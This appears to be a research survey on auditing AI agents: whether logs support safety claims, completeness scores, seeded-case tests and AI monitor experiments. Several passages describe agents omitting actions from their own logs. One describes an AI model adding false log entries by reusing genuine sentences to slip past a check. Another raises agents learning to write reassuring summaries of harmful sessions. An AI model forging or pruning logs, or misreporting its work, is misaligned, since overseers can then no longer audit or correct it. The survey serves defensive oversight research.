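"Our agent is safe" fails before anyone opens a log.

Zhao and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Auditable Agents*, rewrite the email claim for an invented firm. Their version covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. For the claim to hold, a person must have approved a permission naming the recipient and the exact attachment before each email went out. The evidence is the agent's own log, an authorization server's log of permissions, and a mail gateway's log of deliveries.

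For one email, all three logs agree, so that email complied. For another, the agent's log contains only a click on "confirm" in a chat window. The gateway delivered this second email, but the server's log records no permission for it. If the server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the claim.

A third email also has no permission on record, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour. The verdict on this email is "undecidable", because the permission may have existed. In the last case, the gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log shows only three. The email missing from the agent's log is also undecidable, because a person using the same account may have sent it.

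A single violation contradicts the claim, but supporting it takes evidence about every email. Zhao and colleagues therefore add three conditions for agents, which often write their own logs. First, evidence must rule out unrecorded violations, for example a log that the agent can't edit, kept by a gateway that every email must pass through. Second, if the policy requires approval, an independent record must tie the approval to the details that matter, such as the recipient. Third, the auditor must check completeness separately from integrity, because a signature protects only the entries in the log.

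The proof behind these conditions compares two possible histories. In the first, the agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In the second, it also sends a third email without approval and leaves it out of the log. An auditor who reads only the agent's log sees the same two entries in both histories. For the claim that every email was approved, "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a rule that never errs must return "undecidable". Signing the log doesn't help, because the agent can sign the same two entries in either history.

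This standard is demanding. An auditor who accepts some errors might still learn something from an agent's log, for instance if agents that hide emails also tend to leave odd gaps between timestamps. The proof also assumes that an agent may omit actions from the log but never invents them. Zhao and colleagues have not tested the method, but suggest doing so by planting violations and then deleting records.

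### Logs that pass an integrity check and are wrong

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested how far integrity protects against omissions and inventions. They made a harness, the software that runs an agent and usually writes its log, falsify the log in 28 runs. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never wrote in the other 14. The hash chain that cryptographically linked the log's entries verified in all 28 runs, because the log was already false when the harness wrote it.

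Dai and colleagues also kept a separate ledger of the traffic between the harness and the model. Comparing this ledger with the harness's log exposed all 28 falsifications.

The ledger also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, the logs of 19 of the 28 runs in one set were missing model replies, even though they looked complete.

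Dai and colleagues asked two AI models whether logs, some of them missing a reply, were faithful accounts of their runs. The first model flagged 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones. The second flagged 8 of the 14 and 11 of 14 honest ones. Their balanced accuracies were about 56% and 39%, where guessing gives 50%. The samples are small, but there is no sign that either model could detect an omission.

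Comparing logs with the ledger did far better in a larger test with rules fixed in advance. It caught 64 of 66 altered logs and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. In 15 of the unaltered logs, it also found calls that SWE-agent itself had dropped. Both experiments measure how well a check separates faithful logs from unfaithful ones, so a faithful log of a dangerous action would pass.

### One number for completeness

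*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) offers a single score for how complete a log of an AI safety evaluation is. The score measures whether someone could reconstruct the decision that a safety claim depends on. An organisation with thousands of logs may want a score like this for each one.

The scoring tool checks twelve items. Among them are the exact model version, the tools and permissions, the raw messages and tool calls, the errors and retries, and the identity of whoever or whatever scored the run. Each item counts as 1 if it is present, 0.5 if it is partial and 0 if it is missing, and the score is the average. Solozobov applied it to four logs:

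| Log | Present | Partial | Missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public log of a coding agent | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.458 |
| Public log of a web-research agent | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.458 |
| Log from the evaluation software Inspect, with a mock model | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.667 |
| Artificial example | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.833 |

Solozobov reports as a null result that the score fails to separate the two public logs, even though they lack different information. The coding log has its raw messages and tool calls but doesn't identify any scorer or monitor. The web-research log has a scorer's verdict, but its raw messages and tool calls are incomplete. The coding log would therefore be more useful for checking whether the agent deleted a file, and the web-research log for finding out who judged the run acceptable.

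Two of the three items marked "present" for each public log come from outside the log. The person running the tool supplies the purpose of the evaluation, and the tool adds a statement of uncertainty. Without these two items, both logs would score 0.35.

Any average of item scores can hide a missing item that a question needs, because items it doesn't need can make up for the gap. A log with eleven of twelve items scores 0.92 whichever one is missing. Without the list of permissions, the log is useless for checking whether the agent had permission to act, but it may still be good enough for that check if only the error history is missing.

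For this reason, Solozobov's design includes a better summary, which takes the lowest score among the properties that a particular claim depends on. If any one of those properties is missing, the result is zero. The released tool still uses the average, but it also lists the gaps. That list does distinguish the two public logs, and it is the useful output when read with a specific question in mind.

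The score also doesn't depend on how the agent behaved. Solozobov made two artificial logs of the same customer-service exchange about billing and added details to one of them, such as the model version and the monitor's identity. The added details raised the score from 0.542 to 0.667.

### A simulation of missing logs

Complete logs look much more valuable in a simulation from *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (Lim, 2026), a paper about organisations that use another company's AI model and so can't see everything it does. In the simulation, scripted agents handle disputed payments and sometimes make serious mistakes, such as wrongly recommending the release of a payment. Diagnosis succeeded in 0% of cases without logs of the agent's inputs and outputs, 37% with partial logs and 79% with complete logs.

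All the data are synthetic, and much of the result follows from the design. Lim counts a failure as diagnosable when the available evidence is enough to reconstruct it, and complete logs count as more evidence than partial ones. Nobody read a log and tried to explain a failure. The simulation covered 1.35 million cases, so the averages are precise, but they don't test the rule that produced them.

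Even the size of the gap is hard to interpret. Lim varied seven kinds of access, including logs, control over the model version and vendor support, and chose 20 of the 972 possible combinations. Diagnosis succeeded in 5% of cases when the vendor could change the model version without notice and in nearly 100% when the version was fixed. If the chosen combinations tended to pair complete logs with a fixed version, some of the apparent benefit of logging came from fixing the version.

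Lim acknowledges most of this and calls the exercise a check of the framework, not evidence about real payment systems. The simulation does show how to set up such a comparison. But diagnosis starts from a known failure, so even a realistic version would measure how well logs explain failures, not how well they distinguish failures from successes.

### Complete logs that don't discriminate

Completeness checks are most useful for showing that a log lacks the information needed to answer a safety question. If a harmless database query and a harmful one differ only in their arguments, and the log omits the arguments, no reader can tell the two apart from their entries. The auditor still has to check that nothing else in the log, such as the timestamps, distinguishes them.

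Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *CatchBench*, a benchmark for methods of auditing agents, that a low score can result from either a record with too little information or a weak method. Checking the record for missing fields can help an organisation work out which one caused the low score.

Logs that let an auditor answer a question must differ between cases with different answers. If the auditor can always tell whether the information barrier held, then no log of a breach matches a log of a case where the barrier held, and the total variation distance between the two distributions of logs is 1. But the criterion, the coverage rate and the completeness score check only necessary conditions, so they can't establish that a log is sufficient to answer the question.

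The question may also be the wrong one for judging safety. The imaginary firm in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* could prove that a person approved every email it sent in March, even if one of those approved emails gave a client's secrets to a journalist. Its log would perfectly distinguish approved emails from unapproved ones, but might not help at all in telling which emails were harmful.

The earlier log fields A and B are both complete, since each has a value for every action, but only B helps to find unsafe actions. An auditor can tell which kind of field a log contains only by comparing its entries for actions already known to be safe with those for actions known to be unsafe.

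## How to test a record with known safe and unsafe cases

Suppose a company's coding agent writes a short summary at the end of every session, and security staff read the summaries to decide which sessions to investigate. An auditor wants to know whether the summaries of harmful sessions differ from those of harmless ones. The auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the decision that the record should inform and what counts as unsafe. Here the decision is whether to investigate a session, and a session is unsafe if the agent deleted or overwrote files that had nothing to do with its task.
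2. Collect sessions whose ground truth comes from something other than the summaries, such as copies of the file system from before and after. If harmful sessions are too rare, seed some by running the agent in a test environment with instructions that lead it to delete the wrong folder.
3. Match each unsafe session with a safe one on a similar task.
4. Remove the labels, along with anything else that gives away which sessions the auditor seeded, and shuffle the order.
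5. Have readers judge each session from its summary alone. They may answer "investigate", "pass" or "can't tell", and they don't know how many sessions are unsafe.
6. Score a trivial rule on the same sessions, such as flagging the longest summaries, and score the readers again with shuffled labels.
7. Report the hit rate and the false-alarm rate with intervals.

The auditor has to decide in advance how to score "can't tell". Counting it as a pass is reasonable if security staff would leave such a session alone. AI readers rarely give this answer, so a low rate of "can't tell" doesn't mean the record was informative. The models in *The Oversight Gap* chose it only 12.6% of the time on cases that were impossible to decide.

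The other rules also need to be set before anyone reads a record. Dai and colleagues, who compared agents' logs with a separate ledger, needed a list of exemptions for text that the logging software legitimately adds. With their initial list, written before they read the logs, their check flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs. After they read the logs and extended the list, it flagged 1. Neither number reliably estimates how often the check would flag new unaltered logs, so they committed to the rules before the next set of runs.

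### How many cases it takes

The simplest version of the test uses matched pairs. A reader gets two summaries, one from a safe session and one from an unsafe session, and picks the unsafe one. If the summaries don't help the reader tell the sessions apart, the reader will pick correctly about half the time.

If a reader picks correctly in 15 of 20 pairs, the probability of doing at least this well by guessing is 0.02 (one-sided), because 21,700 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 coin tosses contain 15 or more heads. With 14 correct, the probability would be 0.06, which most researchers would not accept as evidence.

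The summaries probably carry some information, but this result doesn't show how much. The reader was right 75% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) of 53% to 89%, so the true accuracy could be barely better than guessing or good enough to rely on.

A small test can also miss a useful record. Field B, the earlier example, shows escalations on 60% of unsafe actions and 5% of safe ones, so a reader using it would pick correctly in 77.5% of pairs on average. With 20 pairs, the reader would have a 28% chance of falling short of the 15 correct picks needed. With 40 pairs, where 26 correct picks are enough, the chance of missing field B falls to about 2%.

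A drawback of pairs is that security staff see only one summary at a time. They must decide how suspicious a summary has to be before they judge the case unsafe. This threshold, called the decision criterion, affects both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, so the auditor also needs judgments of single records.

Suppose readers flag 36 of 60 unsafe sessions and 3 of 60 safe ones. The hit rate is 60%, with an interval from 47% to 71%, and the false-alarm rate is 5%, with an interval from 2% to 14%. If only 1% of real sessions are unsafe, the uncertainty in the false-alarm rate matters more. With a 60% hit rate, between 4% and 26% of flagged sessions would be unsafe, depending on the false-alarm rate. If the auditor instead tested 300 safe sessions and readers flagged 15, that range would narrow to between 7% and 17%. Safe sessions are usually easy to collect, so it makes sense to use many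 more of them than unsafe ones.

A perfect score also needs a confidence interval. If readers catch all 30 seeded unsafe cases, their true miss rate could still be about 10%, since a reader who misses 10% of such cases has a 4% chance (0.9^30) of catching 30 in a row. With 95% confidence, n cases without a miss rule out miss rates above roughly 3/n, so ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 cases. Xu did a similar calculation for AI monitors that made no errors in 80 trials of each kind, and reported that their true accuracy might be as low as 95.5%.

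All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. If five readers judge the same 20 pairs, the auditor has 100 answers but still only 20 pairs, and one badly made pair could mislead all five readers.

### Comparisons with chance and with trivial rules

The auditor can find out what chance alone would produce by randomly reassigning the labels "safe" and "unsafe", scoring the readers' existing answers again, and repeating this a few thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as well as the true labels. For the 20 pairs, it matches the coin-toss calculation. Shuffling is most useful when no formula exists, for example when the reader is a program that the auditor trained on some of the records. In that case, the auditor should retrain the program on each set of shuffled labels. If the retrained programs still average more than 50% balanced accuracy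 on records they weren't trained on, information about the labels is leaking into the test.

Testing trivial rules shows how high a method can score without understanding the cases. Zhao and colleagues do this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, for the part of their CatchBench benchmark where the task is to identify agents with more privileges than they need. The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. A rule that flags every agent scores 0.154 on one of the six data sources and 0.763 on another because the share of over-privileged agents differs (about 8% and 62%, judging by these scores). On a third source, a rule that uses only the order of declarations scores 1.000 because of how that source's makers built the data.

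If flagging long summaries works as well as reading them, the auditor may have accidentally made the seeded sessions longer. Or harmful sessions may also have longer summaries in normal use, in which case length is a real clue that the company can use without extra work. Checking the length of summaries from known real incidents would help decide between these explanations.

The auditor should also check what readers can infer without the record. Dai and colleagues asked three AI models to name the fault that a coding agent had been working on. The models succeeded in 74% to 91% of runs with the agent's log, but in 17% or fewer with only the final code, so most of their success was due to the log.

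A simple program can also be useful when readers do badly. In one of Xu's tests, nine AI models averaged 60.9% balanced accuracy, while a 20-line program that knew the valid values for each field scored 100%. Without the program, an auditor might have blamed the record for the readers' errors.

### A completed test with altered logs

Dai and colleagues carried out most of this procedure, although they compared altered logs with unaltered ones instead of unsafe cases with safe ones. They copied 115 logs of coding agents and, in each copy, removed one entry, rewrote one or added an invented one. Readers saw one log at a time, and the two versions of a log went to separate sessions. Three people read each log, and the majority decided.

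| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 64.5% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% | 63.5% |

Gemini's hit rate is much higher than Claude's, mostly because Gemini flagged more logs overall. Their balanced accuracies are almost the same. A company that can't investigate 42% of its sound logs would have chosen the wrong model if it had seen only the hit rates.

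Dai and colleagues first checked the altered copies for giveaways. They showed a strong AI model both versions of each log side by side, and the copies passed only if the model did no better than chance at picking the altered one. The editing software needed five rounds of repair before its copies passed.

A safety auditor can't copy this check exactly, because the auditor hopes to find a visible difference between safe and unsafe sessions. The auditor can instead show the checker only features that shouldn't matter, such as formatting, dates and folder names.

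### Checking an automated reader

Most companies have too many logs for people to read, so an AI model often reads them. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) explain how to validate such a model, which they call a scanner. The team includes staff of the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart.

They advise comparing the scanner's answers with human labels on a sample that covers every category and includes borderline cases. The sample should also include logs the scanner did not flag, because reviewing only flagged logs can't reveal misses. The people who label the sample should not know the scanner's answers or what the researchers hope to find. AI readers can favor longer outputs, or outputs from models similar to themselves, so researchers should measure these biases in their own data. Anyone who changes the model behind the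 scanner has to validate the whole setup again.

The worked example is a scanner for sessions in which an agent refused a cybersecurity task. Searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed clear refusals, so the scanner used an AI model instead, and its answers were compared with a researcher's labels on 400 sessions. The model got an F1 of 0.998 for whether the agent refused, and chose the correct one of four categories 99.0% of the time.

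They then noticed that some agents had given up by claiming that the task was impossible, so they widened the definition of an indirect refusal and ran the scanner against the validation set again. This is a sensible way to improve a scanner, but the second comparison isn't independent evidence, because they had adjusted the definition to fit those sessions and didn't test it on a fresh sample.

Dubois and colleagues list the right size for a validation sample as an open question. The earlier calculation partly answers it by showing that the number of sessions in the rarest important category matters more than the total. A scanner that caught all 30 refusals in a sample of 400 sessions might still miss 10% of refusals in other sessions.

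Validating a scanner is also different from testing the record. The researcher in this example labelled sessions by reading the same logs as the scanner. That works for refusals, which happen in the log itself. But if an agent deleted a folder and the log omitted the deletion, the researcher and the scanner would both label the session safe, and their agreement would not reveal the omission.

### Four designs that nobody has reported results for

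Janssen has planned an experiment to test the claim that a log must contain the categories and relations that a question depends on. Three panels of experts in fields such as data protection and auditing would judge the same cases, drawn from EU enforcement on automated decisions. The first panel would see only actions, times and permissions. The second would also see how pieces of information were derived from one another, and the third would see the legal categories as well.

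The experts would answer four questions about each case, such as whether protected data had left a controlled environment. Their options would be "yes", "no" or "cannot determine". Two coders would independently establish the correct answers. Janssen would consider the criterion false or trivial if the first panel's success rate on questions about relations were "not distinguishable" from the third's.

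Janssen sets out in advance what would count against the criterion, which is a strength. But the condition needs a minimum panel size, because small panels could fail to show a difference even if the richer log helped a lot. Janssen has not yet set that minimum or recruited the panels. The main measure, the overall share of correct answers, also has a weakness. If the truth were "no" in 80% of cases, an expert who always answered "no" would score 80%. Reporting accuracy separately for the "yes" and "no" cases would solve this.

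*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* suggests planting violations in a complete set of records and then deleting fields, entries or an independent party's log. The testers would also re-sign a shortened log so that its signature still verifies. They would count the auditors' correct verdicts, correct uses of "undecidable" and false reports of violations, and time each check.

This design could show which parts of a record auditors need. If they do equally well without the approval time but fail without the recipient's address, the company knows to protect the address. The design also tests whether auditors stop reporting missing approvals as violations, as they should, once the approval log is gone. Zhao and colleagues have not run this test.

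The third design concerns written reasons. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) argues that the record of a decision should name a condition that would have changed it. He gives the example of recommending one way for users to log in to a phone app, while noting that another would be better if a security review required that cutting off a user take effect at the next request.

The test has two parts. A reader who sees only the record first predicts whether the choice would change under this requirement, and under an irrelevant change such as a new color scheme. The tester then gives the original task to the same AI model again, with and without each change, and withholds the record. The results can come out in four ways:

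| | Model changes its choice | Model keeps its choice |
|---|---|---|
| Reader predicted a change | The record predicted the behavior | The stated condition may be decorative |
| Reader predicted no change | The record may omit a real reason | The record predicted the behavior |

The two mismatches could have other causes, such as missing context or variation between runs, so Lumbroso treats them as grounds for investigation and recommends repeated runs. Because the test measures whether a written reason predicts what the model does, an honest reason for a dangerous choice would pass. An auditor would still have to compare the reasons for safe and unsafe choices.

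Lumbroso has not run the test on any case, but he audited ten entries that should have included a condition that would change the decision. None had such a condition, though all ten included the consequence of a mistake, such as a week of extra work.

Bouzoukas proposes a proof drill in which staff rebuild one recent case from stored records. This is the easiest of the four to start right away. The rebuilt file must contain a timestamped trail from the input to the final action, the version and settings of the system at the time, the sources of the key inputs, and a named owner with any later changes. His example is a customer complaint that an AI tool ranked as low priority.

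A drill tests whether a decision can be reconstructed from the file, but not whether the file can help tell a safe case from an unsafe one. The company passes if the file is complete and easy to follow, even if the complaint deserved a higher priority. The drill also has no second file for comparison.

The company could easily add a comparison to each drill. It would rebuild two complaints that the tool had ranked as low priority, one rightly and one wrongly, and ask an outsider to identify the mistake. After 20 drills, it would have 20 matched pairs.

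Drills need to be repeated even if they only test reconstruction. A company that passes twelve monthly drills on randomly chosen cases might still be unable to reconstruct 22% of its cases. Bouzoukas reports no results from drills.

### What can spoil a test

Xu's first benchmark shows how easily seeded cases can go wrong. In each of its 40 test cases, a service showed a customer either their own data or someone else's. Xu wrote both values by hand and intended that nobody could tell from a single response whose value it was. Two leading AI models independently reviewed the cases, and both approved all 40.

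Xu then counted 28 pairs in which one value was clearly larger, later or of a higher tier than the other. In 25 of them, that value belonged to the other customer. If the direction had been random, a split this uneven would occur about 27 times in a million. A reader could therefore beat chance by distrusting large values, without understanding anything about data leaks.

Three of Xu's findings did not hold on the repaired cases. One model had seemed stuck at 50% whatever help it received, but it reached 79% on the new cases. Monitors that could see the customer's true stored value had seemed to reach 90%, but they now averaged 68.2%, because they had partly relied on the size of the number. The apparent finding that reasoning made monitors worse reversed.

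In the repaired version, each field has four interchangeable values. Software draws two at random and randomly assigns one of them to the customer. Every value is then equally likely to be the customer's own, so its size gives no clue. The two AI reviewers had judged whether the cases were plausible, but this kind of bias doesn't make any single case implausible, and you can find it only by counting across cases.

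Seeding faults at random doesn't guarantee fair cases either. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave AI agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong number on 15% of calls. The chance of at least one fault is 39% for an agent that makes three calls and 80% for one that makes ten. Struggling agents tend to make more calls, so sessions with faults are longer and go worse for reasons unrelated to the faults. A reader who just flagged long sessions would appear good at spotting faults. In a second set of tasks on chemistry, Adeniji and colleagues also ran the same questions without faults, which gives a fairer comparison.

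Their study also shows the danger of taking labels from the record itself. An automatic detector counted an agent as having checked a result only if the agent repeated the calculation. But when the calculator returned, say, 29 instead of 30, some agents used 30 without comment. The detector recorded no check, although they had avoided the error. Agreement between the detector and human reviewers was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An auditor who used these labels as ground truth would have put some sessions in the wrong group before the test began.

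Labels can also be circular, when they come from the same rules the detector uses. *Compliance as a Trust Metric* (2026) describes an automatic auditor for logs of staff activity and patient requests. The synthetic test logs had up to 500,000 entries, 5% of which broke a policy rule. In all ten runs, the auditor reported exactly as many violations as the logs contained. But these were violations of the same rules the auditor checks, so the result shows that it applies its rules correctly, not that it can find harmful access that the rules allow. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, warn that a detector tested only against its own labels can agree with them and still miss unsafe states.

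Even well-made test cases may not resemble the cases that matter. Real unsafe cases usually come from incidents that somebody noticed, and these probably left clearer traces than incidents that went unnoticed. Seeded cases avoid this bias but may be shorter or simpler than real work. When Xu lengthened test sessions from 2 turns to 64, five of seven AI monitors did about as well or better, while the other two lost up to 39 points. Their scores on short sessions had not predicted this drop. An auditor should therefore test sessions of realistic length and report results for real and seeded cases separately.

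A good result can also stop holding once someone tries to falsify the record. Dai and colleagues gave an AI model the rules of their log check and asked it to add false entries that the check would miss. Of its 100 attempts over two rounds, all 65 that used newly written text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the log got past the original check. With a one-line repair made after the first round, the check caught all 50 attempts in the second, even though the model knew about the repair.

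The same thing can happen without an attacker. If a company trains its coding agent partly on whether staff approve of its summaries, the agent may learn to write reassuring summaries of harmful sessions. The company would have to repeat the test after each round of training, with seeded sessions the agent has never seen.

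## Experiments on whether readers use the information in a record

To test whether readers use the information in a record, researchers can control how much information it contains and measure how well readers judge cases from it. Xu's *The Oversight Gap* reports the most precise test of this kind.

### Monitors that missed a visible leak

In Xu's test cases, a user asks for one of 40 kinds of personal data, and an assistant states a value that may belong to another customer. An AI monitor reads the exchange and approves or blocks it. The monitor's prompt describes only its role as the privacy monitor for a service with several customers and its task of deciding whether the session is safe to release.

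Xu controls how visible the leaks are. A hidden leak uses one of the field's four interchangeable values, so it looks just like a correct reply. A visible leak uses a value of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as an address. If 30% of leaks are visible, the total variation distance between records of leaks and records of correct replies is exactly 0.3, and no monitor can exceed 65% balanced accuracy.

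When all the leaks were hidden, all nine AI monitors scored about 50%, which was unavoidable. When all the leaks were visible, the monitors averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%, while Xu's 20-line program scored 100%.

Xu then added an instruction to check whether the value was the right kind for the field and to block the session if it wasn't. Among the seven models tested both ways, the average score rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap to a perfect score. On hidden leaks, the same instruction left their average at 49.2%, so it helped the models use information already in the record without adding any. Xu doesn't explain the remaining 16.2 points.

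These models could evidently tell a blood type from an address. They mostly failed to treat the mismatch as a sign of a leak, partly because of the original prompt. A monitor could reasonably take "your delivery address is O+" for an ordinary software error and approve it, because an error isn't necessarily a privacy breach. Xu acknowledges that other wordings might give quite different results.

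The paper names eight of the nine models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B, Mistral Small 3.2 24B, DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Several date from 2024 and are now generations behind the best models. Xu found no sign that more capable monitors did better, but with nine models only a strong relationship would have shown up. The 60.9% average may therefore not hold for current models.

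### Extra information and an explicit rule

Another set of tests used only hidden leaks, so monitors needed more than the exchange itself. Some monitors also saw a second run of the same request, made after the other customer's data had been changed in a way that should not affect the reply. Others saw the value the service had stored for the user. Xu tested each arrangement with and without an explicit rule to compare the values and block the session if they differed.

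| What the monitor had | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Two runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the user's stored value | 68.2% | 100% |

The top two rows form the controlled two-by-two comparison, with nine models. The bottom row covers only six.

Monitors that had the rule but only one run had to make up a value for the second. In 62% of cases they repeated the value they had just seen, which gave them nothing to flag. When they made up a different value, the rule required them to block the session, but they did so only 15% of the time. Not acting on made-up evidence is sensible, but it left these monitors no better off than before.

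Real information without the rule helped only somewhat. One model scored 49% even though it was given the user's stored value. With the rule, all six models scored 100%, so they could compare two values but often didn't unprompted.

The pattern also held for a real caching bug in software that serves AI models, where readers given two runs and the rule again scored slightly over 90%. It held less well for flattery, meaning whether an assistant's verdict changes with the user's stated opinion. The average was 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o mini, which had scored in the high nineties on leaks, scored 50%, and GPT-4o did worse with the rule (89%) than without it (99%). A company that validates a monitor on one safety property therefore needs to test it again for each additional property.

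The rule must also name the right thing to compare. In one test, replies mentioned a second piece of personal data in passing. Monitors that compared only the requested value caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but 1.4% of leaks in the passing remark. When Xu told the monitors to flag any difference, they caught 90.4% of leaks in the remark but also flagged 75.7% of harmless sessions.

Running a request more times helps the monitor detect leaks if it compares the values stated in the replies. The monitor misses a leak when every run happens to show the same value, which occurs a quarter of the time with two runs and four possible values. Monitors told to compare only the stated value scored 88.4% with two runs and 99.3% with four, even though the wording of the replies varied freely.

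### Other tests of what readers see and what they are asked

Nobody seems to have directly replicated Xu's experiment on current models. Several other experiments from 2026 separate what an AI judge is shown from what it is asked to do, but they mostly use older or smaller models too.

The experiment closest in design is *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), which planted faults in the work of a scripted customer-service agent. In one, the agent refunds an order without checking that the customer is eligible, but its final reply stays the same. The judge's score is the share of faulty runs it flags minus the share of their fault-free originals it flags, so a judge that can't tell them apart scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. The table gives the results for faults that leave the reply unchanged, with Qwen2.5 14B as the judge.

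| | Asked to judge the reply | Asked to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Saw only the reply | 0 | About 0 |
| Saw every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

As in Xu's experiment, an instruction didn't help without the information, and the information helped most when the judge was given both. But the judge still didn't check the reply properly when told to check each step. It usually accepted replies that contained an invented promise, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription.

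Mohammadi also shows that a hit rate can be misleading on its own. The judge that saw only the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on their type, but it flagged the fault-free originals just as often. After an update to the software that ran the model, its hit rates fell to between 20% and 26%, and it still couldn't tell the faulty versions from the originals.

In medicine, information mattered much more than instructions. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 errors in the work of agents that read health records and order drugs and tests. In some cases the agent gave ten times the right dose, and in others it skipped a laboratory check that should have preceded an order. Six models with public weights judged the runs. When they saw only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and did no better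 than chance.

Judges scored higher when they saw the agent's actions, and seeing what the health record had returned added another 0.39 on the same 0-to-1 scale. When they could see everything, they scored 0.75, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 87.5%. Changing the instructions never moved the score by more than 0.10. This may be because every judge also saw the agent's task, which often spelled out what the agent had to check, whereas Xu's original prompt gave monitors no such guidance.

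Some judges noticed an error and still gave a verdict of "safe". Ghafouri reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts, and in nine the judge's explanation acknowledged that the agent had reported a value that contradicted the health record. Adding the agent's reasoning to the oversight record lowered the score on such misreported values by 0.18.

A more expensive judge doesn't necessarily make up for missing information. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had three AI judges check AI-written text for errors, with and without the source the text was supposed to follow. The judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, but all three scored between 56.5% and 58.7% balanced accuracy without the source and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it.

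But naming a kind of error isn't always enough for a judge to catch it, even when the judge has all the information it needs. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave judges the transcript of a medical consultation and a note about it. The judges ranked a flawed note below its correct version 79% to 94% of the time if the flaw was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time if a fact was missing, when guessing would give 50%.

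Rewording the question and taking votes changed how often the judges raised alarms but did not make them usefully better at finding omissions. They did better when they listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 36.9% of notes with omissions and 6.2% of complete notes. This result is modest, but it suggests that an instruction works best when it gives the reader something specific to look for, as Xu's did.

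### Sensitivity and decision criterion

A reader can score badly because safe and unsafe cases look alike to it, or because it sees the difference but flags far too many cases or too few. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study human judgment, separates these. Sensitivity, written d′, is how far apart the two kinds of case look to the reader. The decision criterion, the reader's threshold for flagging a case, is written c. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, in which H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate:

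d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(69%) is about 0.5 and z(93%) is about 1.5. A reader who catches 69% of unsafe cases and flags 31% of safe ones has a d′ of 1 and a c of 0. A more suspicious reader who catches 93% of unsafe cases and flags 69% of safe ones also has a d′ of 1, but a c of −1. Both readers distinguish unsafe cases from safe ones equally well, although the suspicious reader's balanced accuracy is only 62%, compared with 69% for the first reader.

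*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this theory to study AI overseers that receive an answer and an account of how it was checked. The 19 tasks are restaurant recommendations that have to meet several requirements. In one, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. The overseer sees the candidate restaurants, excerpts from real reviews and an assistant's recommendation, which is either correct or breaks one requirement. It then accepts or rejects the recommendation.

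The account came in four levels of detail:

- no account
- a four-step summary
- a walk through every requirement
- the same walk with an added claim to have re-examined one requirement, which was the broken one if the recommendation was wrong

Software wrote the accounts from templates, and every account defended the recommendation. The overseers were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, MiniMax M2.5, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-Next-80B, and they made 4,551 usable judgments.

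Overseers rejected 99.3% of wrong recommendations when given no account and 100% when given the most detailed one, so a confident account did not make them careless. In 98% of these rejections, they correctly named the requirement that the recommendation had broken. But more detail also led them to reject more correct recommendations, raising the average false-alarm rate from 39% to 60%.

Part of the problem was that the reviews didn't show which restaurant they were about. Chen and colleagues repeated the test after labeling each review with the restaurant's name. The table gives the false-alarm rates of the three most affected overseers, from no account to the most detailed one.

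| Overseer | Unlabelled reviews | Labelled reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |

The two Claude models changed little. Their false-alarm rates rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% without labels, but did not clearly rise with labels.

Without labels, about 60% of the reasons overseers gave for false alarms were that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. With labels, they never gave this reason. In about half of the remaining false alarms, the overseer rejected a correct recommendation because no review positively confirmed one of the requirements. A more detailed account contains more claims, so an overseer that requires proof of each one has more to object to. Qwen was about as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100 on average)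 as when it rightly accepted one (94.9).

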